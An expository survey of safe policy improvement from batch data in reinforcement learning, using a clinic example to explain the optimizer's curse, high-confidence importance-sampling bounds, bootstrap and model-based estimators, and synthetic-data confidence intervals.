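# Safe policy improvement from batch data: high-confidence, percentile and baseline-bootstrapping guarantees

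## The problem of replacing a policy using only recorded data

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with learning sequences of decisions from experience. An organisation already makes its decisions by some rule and has recorded what it did and what followed. It wants to find a better rule from that record alone, and to know before switching that the new rule is very unlikely to do worse than the old one. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, give the examples of companies, hospitals and investors, where a manager will usually refuse to deploy an untested strategy without some assurance of how it compares with the current one. Testing the new rule in practice often doesn't solve the problem. In crop management or clinical tests, the outcome of a treatment can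 take years to show, as Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, so a bad change can do harm for a long time.

Batch reinforcement learning, more recently called offline reinforcement learning, is learning from a fixed record. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) calls the same setting fixed-dataset policy optimization.

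### A clinic as a Markov decision process

Suppose a clinic sees patients with a chronic illness once a month. At each visit the doctor records the patient's state $x$, mild or severe, and chooses an action $a$: the standard drug, a new drug, or no drug. The reward $r$ is 1 if the patient can work throughout the following month and 0 if not. The patient's state at the next visit is $x'$.

A Markov decision process (MDP) models such a situation mathematically. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R(x,a)$, transition probabilities $P(x'|x,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For example, if a patient in the severe state on the standard drug has a 40% chance of being in the mild state next month, that chance must be the same whether the illness began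 last month or ten years ago. If the chance depends on how long the patient has been ill, the state must include that duration.

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|x)$ of each action in each state. Its performance in an environment $M$ is the expected total of discounted rewards:

$$\rho(\pi, M) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, a good month a year from now counts for about 0.54 of a good month today, and the clinic's performance lies between 0 and $1/(1-0.95) = 20$. The true environment $M^*$ is unknown, and $\rho(\pi)$ alone means the performance of $\pi$ in $M^*$.

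The policy now in use is the baseline, $\pi_b$. The policy that generated the data is the behaviour policy. At many clinics the two are the same, but the records may also come from an older protocol. The batch data $D$ are a list of entries $(x, a, r, x')$, and $N_D(x,a)$ counts how often action $a$ occurs in state $x$. From these counts comes the estimated model $\hat M$, which takes observed frequencies for true probabilities, in the notation of Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, more or less:

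$$\hat P(x'|x,a) = \frac{N_D(x,a,x')}{N_D(x,a)}$$

If 900 severe patients took the standard drug and 360 were mild a month later, the estimate is 0.4. If two severe patients took the new drug and both were mild a month later, the estimate is 1.

All of this assumes that the clinic's environment does not change. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) gives the example of bacteria that become resistant to a treatment after the clinic has collected its data. Calculations from the old records will then overestimate how well the treatment works, and no confidence level accounts for that error.

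### Why the best policy in the estimated model can be a bad one

The obvious procedure is to compute the policy with the highest performance in $\hat M$ and deploy it. To see what goes wrong, shrink the clinic to a single decision. The standard drug helps 60% of patients, and the records hold 1,000 uses of it. There are also ten alternative drugs, each of which helps only 30%, and the records hold two uses of each. The chance that a given alternative succeeds both times is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

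$$1 - (1 - 0.09)^{10} \approx 0.61$$

So in about six cases out of ten, the estimated model contains a drug with a perfect record, and optimisation picks it. The clinic expects a success rate of 100% and gets 30%, half its previous rate. With fifty such alternatives, the chance that at least one has a perfect record rises to 99%. If each of the ten drugs had been used twenty times, the chance that any of them reached an observed rate of even 60% would be about 5%.

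Each estimate here is unbiased, but choosing the maximum introduces bias. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decision analysis in general. Anyone who picks the option with the highest unbiased but noisy estimate should expect its true value to be lower than that estimate. In the paper's smallest example, which EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one, so the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

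Buckman and colleagues give a more extreme example. One action succeeds with probability 0.99, and the data contain 10,000 tries of it. Another 999 actions each succeed with probability 0.01, and the data contain one try of each. With probability $1 - 4 \times 10^{-5}$, at least one of these 999 will have succeeded on its only try, while the good action will almost surely have failed at least once in 10,000 tries. Choosing the action with the highest estimate therefore nearly always selects one of the worst actions. Ten thousand more tries of the good action would not change this, because the data would still contain only one try of each of the others.

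Even with few actions per state, a learner may have a very large number of options, because it must choose a whole policy and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Three actions in two states give nine deterministic policies; three actions in twenty states give about 3.5 billion. Errors in the estimated value of one state also affect the estimates for states that lead to it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, gives an example in which moving right from the start ends the episode with reward 0, while moving left leads to a second state with many actions, each worth −0.1 on average with a standard deviation of 1. Moving right is better on average, but some action in the second state is likely to look profitable by luck, and the learner then overestimates the value of moving left. At the clinic, an overrated drug for severe patients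 would make the severe state look harmless, and the computed policy might stop treating mild patients.

Buckman and colleagues prove a bound that shows why errors in the two directions matter so differently. Write $\hat\rho(\pi)$ for performance in the estimated model, $\pi^*$ for the truly best policy and $\hat\pi$ for the policy that maximises $\hat\rho$. Then

$$\rho(\pi^*) - \rho(\hat\pi) \le \inf_\pi \big( [\rho(\pi^*) - \rho(\pi)] + [\rho(\pi) - \hat\rho(\pi)] \big) + \sup_\pi \big( \hat\rho(\pi) - \rho(\pi) \big)$$

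The left side is the loss from trusting the model. The first term on the right is small if there is a good policy that the model does not underrate by much. The last term is the model's largest overestimate of any policy's value, so a single overrated policy is enough to make it large. In the ten-drug example, the first term is close to 0 because the model's estimate for the standard drug is about right, but one lucky alternative makes the last term $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$, while the actual loss is 0.3.

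Petrik and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a bound for MDPs. Let $e$ be the largest error in the estimated transition probabilities over all state-action pairs, where the error for one pair is the sum of the absolute differences over next states. The loss of $\hat\pi$ relative to the optimal policy is at most $2\gamma R_{\max} e/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value. With the clinic's numbers this is $760\,e$. Since performance ranges from 0 to 20, the bound is informative only if the error is below about 0.026 for every pair, including those with drugs that the clinic hardly ever prescribes. For a pair with no data, the error can be as large as 2. Petrik and colleagues conclude that $\hat\pi$ is not guaranteed to be at least as good as the baseline.

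Buckman and colleagues argue that this is the usual case outside constructed examples, because most real tasks have many bad policies and few good ones, and the data contain little information about most of them. They do not prove this claim about typical tasks, but they cite experiments on Atari games in which unguarded optimisation did well on extremely large and varied datasets and collapsed on smaller or less varied ones. The danger disappears with enough observations of every state-action pair, but a formal guarantee requires a substantial number of them, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reiterates.

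As a remedy, Buckman and colleagues propose pessimism, which means judging each option by a lower bound on its value. A drug with a 22% success rate would succeed in two tries out of two about 5% of the time, so the 95% lower bound for the lucky drug is 22%. The standard drug, with around 600 successes in 1,000 tries, has a lower bound of about 57%, so the clinic keeps it.

### Versions of the guarantee

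A safe method returns a new policy only if it can guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy performs no worse than a reference level. The user chooses the failure probability $\delta$, often 0.05. Authors define the other details of the guarantee differently, and results under one version do not automatically carry over to another.

The two definitions use different reference levels. Thomas calls a policy bad if $\rho(\pi) < \rho^-$, where $\rho^-$ is a fixed number that the user supplies, while Petrik and colleagues call a policy safe if $\rho(\pi) \ge \rho(\pi_b)$, where $\rho(\pi_b)$ is the baseline's true performance. The two coincide if the user knows $\rho(\pi_b)$ exactly and sets $\rho^-$ to it. In *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2015) assume that $\rho(\pi_b)$ is known, because the baseline's own records are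 often plentiful enough to estimate it accurately. But the estimate can still be wrong. If the clinic's true performance is 12.0 and the user sets $\rho^-$ to 11.8, the average in its records, a new policy worth 11.9 exceeds $\rho^-$ but is worse than the baseline.

The choice also determines what information a method needs. A method that uses a fixed number needs no description of the baseline. The method of Laroche and colleagues needs the baseline's action probabilities. They consider it more natural to assume access to these, since the purpose is to improve an existing policy. It surely is for a website whose current policy is software. Doctors have no explicit formula for their decisions, but *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* points out that one can estimate the baseline from the data.

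Then there is the tolerance $\zeta$. Petrik and colleagues ask for no shortfall at all. Laroche and colleagues, and Engelen and colleagues after them, ask only that

$$\rho(\pi) \ge \rho(\pi_b) - \zeta$$

With $\zeta = 1$, the guarantee would still hold even if the clinic lost a twentieth of the performance range, so a high confidence level means little unless $\zeta$ is also known.

The least visible difference is in what the probability refers to. For Thomas the environment, $\rho^-$ and $\delta$ are fixed and the data are random. If the clinic could live through the same years many times over, with different patients each time, the method would return a bad policy in fewer than a fraction $\delta$ of the repetitions. Laroche and colleagues start from a criterion in which the data are fixed and the environment is uncertain:

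$$\mathbb{P}\big(\rho(\pi, M) \ge \rho(\pi_b, M) - \zeta \;\big|\; M \sim \mathbb{P}(\cdot|D)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\mathbb{P}(\cdot|D)$ is the posterior distribution over environment models, obtained by updating a prior on the one recorded dataset $D$. This is the Bayesian interpretation of the probability, whereas the frequentist interpretation defines it over repeated datasets.

### Doing nothing always satisfies it

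None of these versions requires a method to replace the baseline. In Petrik and colleagues' formulation, the baseline is itself an admissible answer, with an improvement of zero. Chow and colleagues' algorithms return the baseline whenever a new policy fails their test, whereas Thomas's method returns "No Solution Found". This difference matters when the user sets $\rho^-$ above the baseline's performance, because the baseline then counts as a bad policy and returning it would be a failure.

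A method that never proposes a policy is therefore perfectly safe. Thomas points out that, under the frequentist guarantee, a policy returned by a safe method is not necessarily good with probability $1-\delta$. Suppose a method ignores the data, answers "No Solution Found" 95% of the time and otherwise returns an arbitrary policy, and the user has set $\rho^-$ higher than any policy can reach. If a hundred clinics use this method, about five receive a policy, and all of those policies are bad. The method still keeps its failure rate to 5%, because the guarantee covers all runs, including those that return no policy.

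An evaluation should therefore count improvements as well as failures, since a method that always keeps the baseline would have none of either. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports how often a method returns a policy worse than the baseline (the mistake rate), how often it returns a strictly better one (the improvement rate), and the average gain. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the paper's method kept the mistake rate at or below 0.05.

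### What "safe" leaves out

In this literature, "safe" refers only to the risk of ending up with a lower expected return because the data were limited. Laroche and colleagues call safety an overloaded term, and other work uses it to mean keeping a robot out of hazardous regions or ensuring that people can interrupt a system. A policy can be safe with respect to expected return and still visit dangerous states. If the clinic's reward measures only whether patients can work, a drug that helps most people and gravely harms a few may well raise performance. Thomas raises the related worry that a reward function may fail to express what its designers wanted, in which case increasing $\rho$ may not improve anything they care about.

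In online safe reinforcement learning, the learner acts in the environment while it learns, and researchers restrict what it may try. Shielding, for example, blocks actions that could lead to forbidden states. Engelen and colleagues stress that such methods still depend on exploration, which safe policy improvement rules out.

An algorithm that can collect new data can offer a stronger guarantee. Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford introduced in 2002, runs the current policy to collect as much data as it needs. Thomas explains that if the current policy is far enough from optimal, the algorithm guarantees with high probability that it will change the policy for the better. But it can need a lot of data. On a small grid problem, Thomas found that it needed more trajectories for a single improvement than his own methods needed to get close to the optimum, though he adds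 that its inventors never meant it for such use.

Methods that use only recorded data fall into three families. High-confidence methods use importance weights, which correct for how much more or less likely the new policy is to take the logged actions than the policy that collected the data, and return a new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its performance is high enough. Percentile methods choose the policy that performs best at a fixed low percentile under a posterior over environment models, often by optimising for the worst case in a set of plausible models. Baseline bootstrapping optimises the policy in the estimated model but copies the baseline's action probability for every state-action pair with too few observations.

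## Lower bounds on a new policy's performance from logged data

The 22% lower bound on the lucky drug came from patients who had taken it, but no patients have yet been treated under a new policy. The clinic's records show only what happened under the behaviour policy, which made some of the choices that the new policy would make and many that it would not. High-confidence off-policy evaluation uses such records to compute a lower bound on the new policy's true performance that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The clinic could then switch only if that bound exceeds its present performance.

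### The importance-weighted return

One patient's trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states, actions and rewards over $T$ visits. Let $G(\tau)$ be its total discounted reward, rescaled so that the worst possible total is 0 and the best is 1. In this section $\rho(\pi)$ is the average of $G$ under $\pi$, so it also lies between 0 and 1. A trajectory has the probability

$$\Pr(\tau|\pi) = d(x_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t|x_t)\,P(r_t, x_{t+1}|x_t,a_t)$$

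where $d$ gives the probabilities of the first state. Only the factors $\pi(a_t|x_t)$ depend on the policy. If we divide the trajectory's probability under the new policy by its probability under the behaviour policy, everything about the environment cancels, and what remains is the importance weight:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t|x_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|x_t)}$$

(Here $\pi_b$ is both the baseline and the behaviour policy.) The importance-weighted return is $w(\tau)G(\tau)$. Its average over data from the behaviour policy equals the new policy's performance, as Thomas derives:

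$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[wG] = \sum_\tau \Pr(\tau|\pi_b)\,\frac{\Pr(\tau|\pi)}{\Pr(\tau|\pi_b)}\,G(\tau) = \sum_\tau \Pr(\tau|\pi)\,G(\tau) = \rho(\pi)$$

So the clinic needs only the probabilities with which the old and new policies choose each action, not knowledge of how any drug affects the illness. Even these probabilities can be hard to obtain when doctors make the choices.

In this example, each patient has two visits. In the records, doctors prescribed the new drug at a quarter of visits and the standard drug at the rest. The new policy would prescribe each drug half the time. The ratio is therefore 2 for every new-drug visit and 2/3 for every standard-drug visit. The return is the share of the two months in which the patient could work. The averages below are invented.

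| Drugs at the two visits | Probability in the records | Weight | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| new, new | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.9 |
| new, standard | 0.1875 | 4/3 | 0.7 |
| standard, new | 0.1875 | 4/3 | 0.6 |
| standard, standard | 0.5625 | 4/9 | 0.4 |

Without weights, the average return in the records is 0.525, which is the old policy's performance. With weights, it is $0.225 + 0.175 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.65$. This matches the new policy's performance, since that policy would produce each of the four sequences a quarter of the time and the plain average of the last column is 0.65. But the estimate from a single patient is of little use. A patient who took the new drug twice and worked in both months has a weighted return of 4, four times the highest possible return.

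The derivation assumes that the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. If no doctor ever prescribed the new drug twice in a row, the first row would never occur, and the estimate would average 0.425 instead of 0.65. The estimate is too low because returns cannot be negative and anything missing from the data counts as zero. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) prove in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* that missing actions never make the estimate too high on average, so a lower bound computed from the weighted returns remains valid. The bound becomes less useful the more the new policy relies on untried actions.

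### How the weights grow with the horizon

Now suppose the doctors prescribed the new drug at 10% of visits and the new policy would prescribe it at 90%. The ratio at a single visit is 9 with probability 0.1 and 1/9 with probability 0.9. The ratio averages 1, and its square averages about 8.1. Over several visits the ratios multiply, and so do these averages. After 20 visits the largest possible weight is $9^{20} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$, and the variance is about $8.1^{20}$, or $1.5 \times 10^{18}$.

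The average weight is still 1, but hardly any patient has a weight near 1. A patient's weight reaches 1 only if they received the new drug at ten or more of the 20 visits, which happens to about seven patients in a million. With 100,000 patients, there is about a 50% chance that none has a weight of 1 or more, in which case the estimate is close to zero however good the new policy is. If the new policy is deterministic and the behaviour policy picks one of three drugs at random each month for twelve months, only one patient in 531,441 follows the new policy's prescriptions throughout, and every other patient has a weight of zero.

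Thomas illustrates this with a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square for up to 100 steps. The behaviour policy chose among four directions at random, and the new policy was considerably better. Over 500,000 trajectories, the weighted returns averaged 0.900, which matched the true performance to three decimal places. Yet about 70% of them were close to zero, and the largest was 68. The two policies' action probabilities allowed a weighted return as large as $8.9 \times 10^{59}$. Thomas argues that examining the problem more closely often cannot rule out such values. A good policy might walk to a rewarding square and repeat one move there until the episode ends. A random policy could produce the same path by chance, and about 96 identical moves would give that path a weight of around $4^{96}$.

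Per-decision importance sampling avoids some unnecessary variance by weighting each reward only by the ratios up to that point. For example, a prescription in June cannot affect whether the patient worked in March, so the March reward needs only the ratios up to March. The estimator is still unbiased, and on the same gridworld data its estimates ranged from about 0.8 to 1.6. But the theoretical range remained about $\pm 10^{58}$, and the possibility of huge negative values is a problem for lower bounds. Thomas removes that possibility by subtracting the lowest possible reward from every reward before weighting, then adding back the total amount subtracted.

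### Four bounds and one set of data

An average of weighted returns is only an estimate. A concentration inequality converts it into a bound by limiting how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. Write $X_1, \dots, X_n$ for the weighted returns, $\bar X$ for their average, $s$ for their standard deviation and $b$ for the largest value that any of them could take. Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

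$$\rho(\pi) \ge \bar X - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

It uses nothing about the data except the average, so it has to allow for the worst distribution between 0 and $b$. The empirical Bernstein inequality, in the form that Maurer and Pontil proved in 2009, also uses the observed spread:

$$\rho(\pi) \ge \bar X - s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

The term containing the range $b$ now shrinks as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, which improves the bound, but not enough when $b$ has ten or twenty digits.

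Anderson's inequality from 1969 does not involve $b$ at all. It sorts the returns so that $z_1 \le \dots \le z_n$, sets $z_0 = 0$, and states

$$\rho(\pi) \ge z_n - \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(z_{i+1}-z_i)\min\left\{1,\ \frac{i}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\right\}$$

The square root in the formula is the largest gap to expect between the observed share of returns below any given value and the true share. In the worst case, that fraction of the returns is at the top of the sample by luck and should be zero. With 100,000 returns and $\delta = 0.05$, the fraction is 0.43%, so the bound is the average after replacing the 430 or so largest returns with zeros. The inequality holds only for identically distributed returns, so the data must come from a single behaviour policy.

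Thomas and colleagues wanted a bound that ignores $b$, as Anderson's does, without throwing away so much. Their idea is to cap every return at a threshold $c$, with $Y_i = \min\{X_i, c\}$. No $Y_i$ is larger than the corresponding $X_i$, so the true average of the $Y_i$ cannot exceed that of the $X_i$, and any lower bound on the first is also a lower bound on the second. The $Y_i$ lie between 0 and $c$, so the empirical Bernstein inequality applies to them with $c$ in place of $b$:

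$$\rho(\pi) \ge \bar Y - s_Y\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

The cap works because a lower bound only has to avoid overestimating performance. Very large returns missing from the sample would raise the true average, so a lower bound can safely ignore them, but an upper bound cannot. The full theorem allows a different cap for each return, so it also covers data from several behaviour policies.

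A high $c$ makes the last term large, but a low $c$ removes much of the average that the bound is supposed to capture. In the paper's test problem the best value was around 100. At that value, with 100,000 returns, the last term lowers the bound by about 0.009. Setting $c = b$ gives the ordinary empirical Bernstein bound.

The theorem requires a threshold $c$ that does not depend on the returns used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues set aside 1/20 of the data for choosing it. From the average and spread of the capped returns in this part, they predict the bound that each possible $c$ would give on the other 19/20, and they take the $c$ with the highest prediction, subject to a minimum of 1. They call the procedure ad hoc. In his later dissertation, Thomas uses 1/5 of the data, reasoning that this wastes at most 20%. A 2013 method by Bottou and colleagues sets the cut-off at the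 fifth-largest weight in the same data that it then evaluates. Thomas classes it as approximate for that reason, and it gave looser bounds than his own method in every gridworld experiment.

The test problem was mountain car, a standard simulation in which an underpowered car must first reverse up one hill to gain the momentum to climb another. Thomas and colleagues recorded 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps under a mediocre policy and evaluated a second policy, obtained by adjusting the first in the direction of improvement. The weighted returns averaged 0.191.

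| Inequality | Dependence on the range | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated (Thomas and colleagues) | only on $c$ | 0.154 |
| Anderson | none | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | $b/n$ | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | $b/\sqrt n$ | −5,831,000 |

Performance cannot be negative, so the last two bounds are uninformative. The largest weighted return in the sample was about 316, while the largest possible one was over a billion. (The paper gives $10^{9.4}$; the two negative bounds imply about $1.5 \times 10^9$.) A ratio of just under 3 at each of 20 steps is enough to produce a maximum this large. In Anderson's result, replacing the top 0.43% of returns with zeros reduced the average from 0.191 to 0.055, so about 430 of the 100,000 trajectories supplied some 70% of the estimate.

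The ranking held on the gridworld for several pairs of policies. Hoeffding's and the empirical Bernstein inequality never produced a bound above zero. A lower bound is exact if it exceeds the true performance with probability at most $\delta$. The truncated bound was the tightest of the exact ones in nearly every case. Anderson's was tighter only in some cases with few trajectories, where both were too loose to be of much use. In these runs the exact bounds exceeded the true performance close to 0% of the time, although $\delta$ was 5%, so they were looser than they needed to be.

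### Accepting an error rate of about δ

Approximate bounds aim for an error rate near $\delta$ and may exceed it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, compare the truncated bound with two of them. Student's t-test treats the average of the weighted returns as normally distributed, which gives

$$\rho(\pi) \gtrsim \bar X - \frac{s}{\sqrt n}\,t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$$

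where $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ is a percentile of Student's t distribution, about 1.65 for a large sample and $\delta = 0.05$. The central limit theorem makes the assumption true in the limit. Long tails can postpone that limit well beyond the sample sizes at which statisticians usually stop worrying.

The other method is the statistical bootstrap, which is unrelated to baseline bootstrapping despite the shared name. It draws $n$ returns at random, with replacement, from the $n$ observed ones and averages them. After 2,000 repetitions, the spread of these averages approximates the unknown spread of $\bar X$, and roughly the hundredth-lowest average serves as the 95% lower bound. The bias-corrected and accelerated version, BCa, adjusts which average is used as the bound to allow for bias and skew. The bootstrap assumes that the sample resembles the true distribution closely enough for resampling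 to imitate new data.

To measure the error rates, Thomas and colleagues drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, whose true mean is 100, and computed 95% lower bounds. Over 100,000 trials at each size, the truncated bound was never above the true mean. The t-test's error rate was below 5% on small samples and approached 5% on large ones. BCa's was around 5% at every size, and slightly above 5% in a longer version of the test, with a million trials, in Thomas's dissertation.

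The upper tail of this distribution only weakly resembles that of importance-weighted returns, although Thomas and colleagues chose it for that resemblance. About four in 100 million draws from it exceed ten times the mean, whereas the largest of the 100,000 mountain-car returns was more than 1,600 times the mean. The gridworld provides better evidence because Thomas used real weighted returns there, and he again found error rates of about 5% for both methods. But each rate is based on only 100 trials, and five errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 11%.

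Thomas and colleagues call a method semi-safe if one false but reasonable assumption is all that keeps it from being safe. They think the normality assumption may matter less than one that all these methods share, that the environment stays the same and fits the model. They also point out that medical researchers routinely rely on BCa, though this is better evidence of its reputation than of its accuracy on tails this long. Still, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, put the saving in data at an order of magnitude compared with concentration inequalities.

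### Dividing by the sum of the weights

All the estimates so far divide the total of the weighted returns by $n$. Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{W}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The estimate is a weighted average of observed returns, so it always lies between 0 and 1, and a single huge weight distorts it far less. However, the estimate is biased. With one trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's return, which on average equals the old policy's performance. As data accumulate, the estimate moves towards the new policy's performance.

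Thomas combined a per-decision version of this estimator with BCa and got the tightest bounds of any method he tried. These bounds assume there are enough data for the bias to have faded. When he used data from a policy with a performance of about 0.97 to evaluate a worse one, the lower bounds from small samples were on average higher than the worse policy's true performance. He considers this tolerable if the aim is only to check whether the new policy beats the old one. The bias pulls the estimate towards the old policy's performance, not beyond it, so a bad policy tends to look about as good as the old one and still fails the comparison. The bias can still mislead someone who wants to know the new policy's performance itself.

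Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, prove a bound for the same estimator that holds for finite samples. For any $u \ge 2$, with probability at least $1-2e^{-u}$,

$$\rho(\pi) \ge B\,\big(\hat\rho_{\text{W}}(\pi) - \epsilon\big) - \sqrt{\frac{u}{2n}}$$

with zero in place of any negative result. The term $\epsilon$ reflects the variance of the normalised weights. The factor $B$ is at most 1 and corrects for the bias, shrinking as the two policies diverge. $B$ depends on the recorded states and the two policies' action probabilities, and $\epsilon$ depends on the recorded actions as well. Neither involves the rewards, so a computer can approximate both by drawing fresh actions from the behaviour policy over and over.

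The variance term is closely related to the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, which estimates how many records from the new policy would be as informative as the logged data. In the example with ratios of 9 and 1/9, 100 one-visit records have an effective sample size of about 12. Each further visit divides this size by 8.1 on average, so normalising the weights does not remove the problem of long horizons.

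Kuzborskij and colleagues avoid that problem by considering only single decisions. They also assume that the behaviour policy is known and that rewards are "one-hot", meaning that in every situation exactly one action earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. This fits a program that guesses a label and learns only whether the guess was right. At the clinic, it would mean that exactly one drug works for each patient, and always works. They report tighter bounds and better choices among policies than with competing methods on synthetic and real datasets that fit these conditions.

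### Adding a model of the environment

Simulating a policy in the estimated model $\hat M$ gives an estimate of its return without importance weights. Hanna and colleagues combine this with the bootstrap. They resample whole trajectories, build a model from each resampled dataset, simulate the new policy in it and record the average return. After 2,000 rounds, the 5th percentile of these averages is the approximate 95% lower bound. This method works for deterministic policies, where importance weights are useless, and for data from an unknown behaviour policy, where they are unavailable.

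The tightness of these bounds depends on whether the model can represent the true dynamics. Hanna and colleagues tested this on CliffWorld, a simulation with linear dynamics in which an agent steers around cliffs towards a goal. They fitted one set of models by linear regression and another using only the squares and cubes of the state variables. The wrong models quickly settled on a lower bound that was too low, and more data did not help. This error happened to be harmless, but a different wrong model could just as well settle on a bound that is too high. The model also needs an assumption about state-action pairs that are missing from the data. In their mountain-car experiment, Hanna and colleagues assumed that the car stays where it is in such cases, which is a cautious choice.

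They also derive a limit on the error that a wrong model can cause, but this limit grows with the largest possible return, and subtracting it from the bound would cancel most of the gain. The limit's formula also reintroduces importance weights. A model fitted to the old policy's data may be inaccurate in the states the new policy would visit, even if it is accurate in those the old policy visited.

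Doubly robust estimators use weights and a model together. For a single decision in state $x$ with action $a$ and reward $r$, let $\hat q(x,a)$ be the model's predicted reward and $\hat v(x)$ the average prediction over the actions that the new policy would take. The estimate is

$$\hat v(x) + w\,\big(r - \hat q(x,a)\big)$$

The model supplies a first guess, and the weighted data correct it. Suppose the clinic scored each month on a scale from 0 to 1, the model predicted 0.8 and the actual score was 0.9. A weight of 9 would then multiply the error of 0.1 instead of the full score of 0.9. The corrections cancel the model's errors on average, as long as the weights are right. Even a good model cannot remove variation in the outcomes themselves, such as when two identical patients respond differently to the same drug.

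Hanna and colleagues also apply the bootstrap to the weighted doubly robust estimator, which uses a model to correct the estimate at every step and divides by the sum of the weights. With enough data, a wrong model no longer biases the result. With little data, the estimate is biased towards the old policy's performance, like other weighted estimators, and a poor model can make it worse. On CliffWorld, with wrong models, this method gave looser bounds than plain weighting until the dataset was fairly large. In general, however, both of their methods came close to the true value with fewer trajectories than methods that use weights alone. Their error rates were near or below 5%, except in mountain car with only two trajectories, where any of the methods could exceed it. The published comparison of tightness averages only the lower bounds that fell below the true value, so it should be read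 together with the error rates. Hanna and colleagues still recommend exact bounds to anyone who needs a strict guarantee and has enough data.

### Worst cases and synthetic data

A distributionally robust bound is the lowest average return among all distributions within some distance of the observed one. Anderson's inequality is a bound of this type. Its distance is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions, and the allowed gap is wide enough to make the guarantee exact. Other distances give tighter bounds. If the distance is the mean squared change in the relative weights of the observed returns, the lowest average is (for small changes) the sample average minus a multiple of the standard deviation, as in the t-test. Setting the multiple as low as the t-test does makes the guarantee approximate in the same way. The bound is tighter because the set of distributions is smaller,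 and it relies on the assumption that this smaller set still contains the true distribution.

Chow and colleagues apply the idea to the environment model, taking the policy's worst performance over all transition probabilities near the estimated ones. Hanna and colleagues object that this requires a limit on the error of every transition, which is not available when states are continuous.

When the records contain too little of what the new policy would do, it is tempting to generate the missing trajectories artificially. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, construct confidence intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic data. They draw on prediction-powered inference, a technique for combining a few measured outcomes with a large number of predictions:

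$$\hat\theta = \bar f_{\text{all}} + \big(\bar Y - \bar f_{\text{measured}}\big)$$

Here $\bar f_{\text{all}}$ is the average of the many predictions, $\bar Y$ is the average measured outcome, and $\bar f_{\text{measured}}$ is the average prediction for the measured cases.

If the predictions average 0.70 and the measured outcomes average 0.08 below the predictions for the same cases, the estimate is 0.62. Using the predictions reduces the variance, and correcting them with the measurements removes their bias, much as in a doubly robust estimator. DR-PPI, one of the two methods in *PERRY*, adapts this approach to trajectories and estimates a policy's average performance over all patients.

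The other, CP-Gen, estimates performance for patients who start in a particular state, such as a given stage of a disease. It fits a generative model to half of the real trajectories and compares real returns with synthetic ones from the same starting state. From the differences, it derives a range that should contain the difference for a new pair with the chosen probability, and it adds this range to the synthetic estimate. This technique, conformal prediction, needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it requires comparison data from the situation of interest, which here is the new policy. The real trajectories come from the old policy, so Mandyam and colleagues reweight them using approximate weights.

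Mandyam and colleagues report that their intervals contained the true values as often as intended, both in simulations of inventory control, robot control and sepsis treatment and on MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records. The intervals were at least as tight as those from the best methods that use only real data. They prove that the coverage is correct either in the limit of large samples or up to a small error. The theory assumes the behaviour policy is known, although they had to estimate it in some experiments. Synthetic trajectories can fill gaps in the first guess, but the correction still comes from real ones, so the method also depends on the old policy having at least occasionally done what the new policy would do.

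## Choosing a candidate policy and testing it on held-out data

A lower bound computed from logged data holds for a policy chosen without looking at those data. But a clinic that wants to improve usually has no such policy, so it has to use its records both to find a better policy and to show that this policy is safe.

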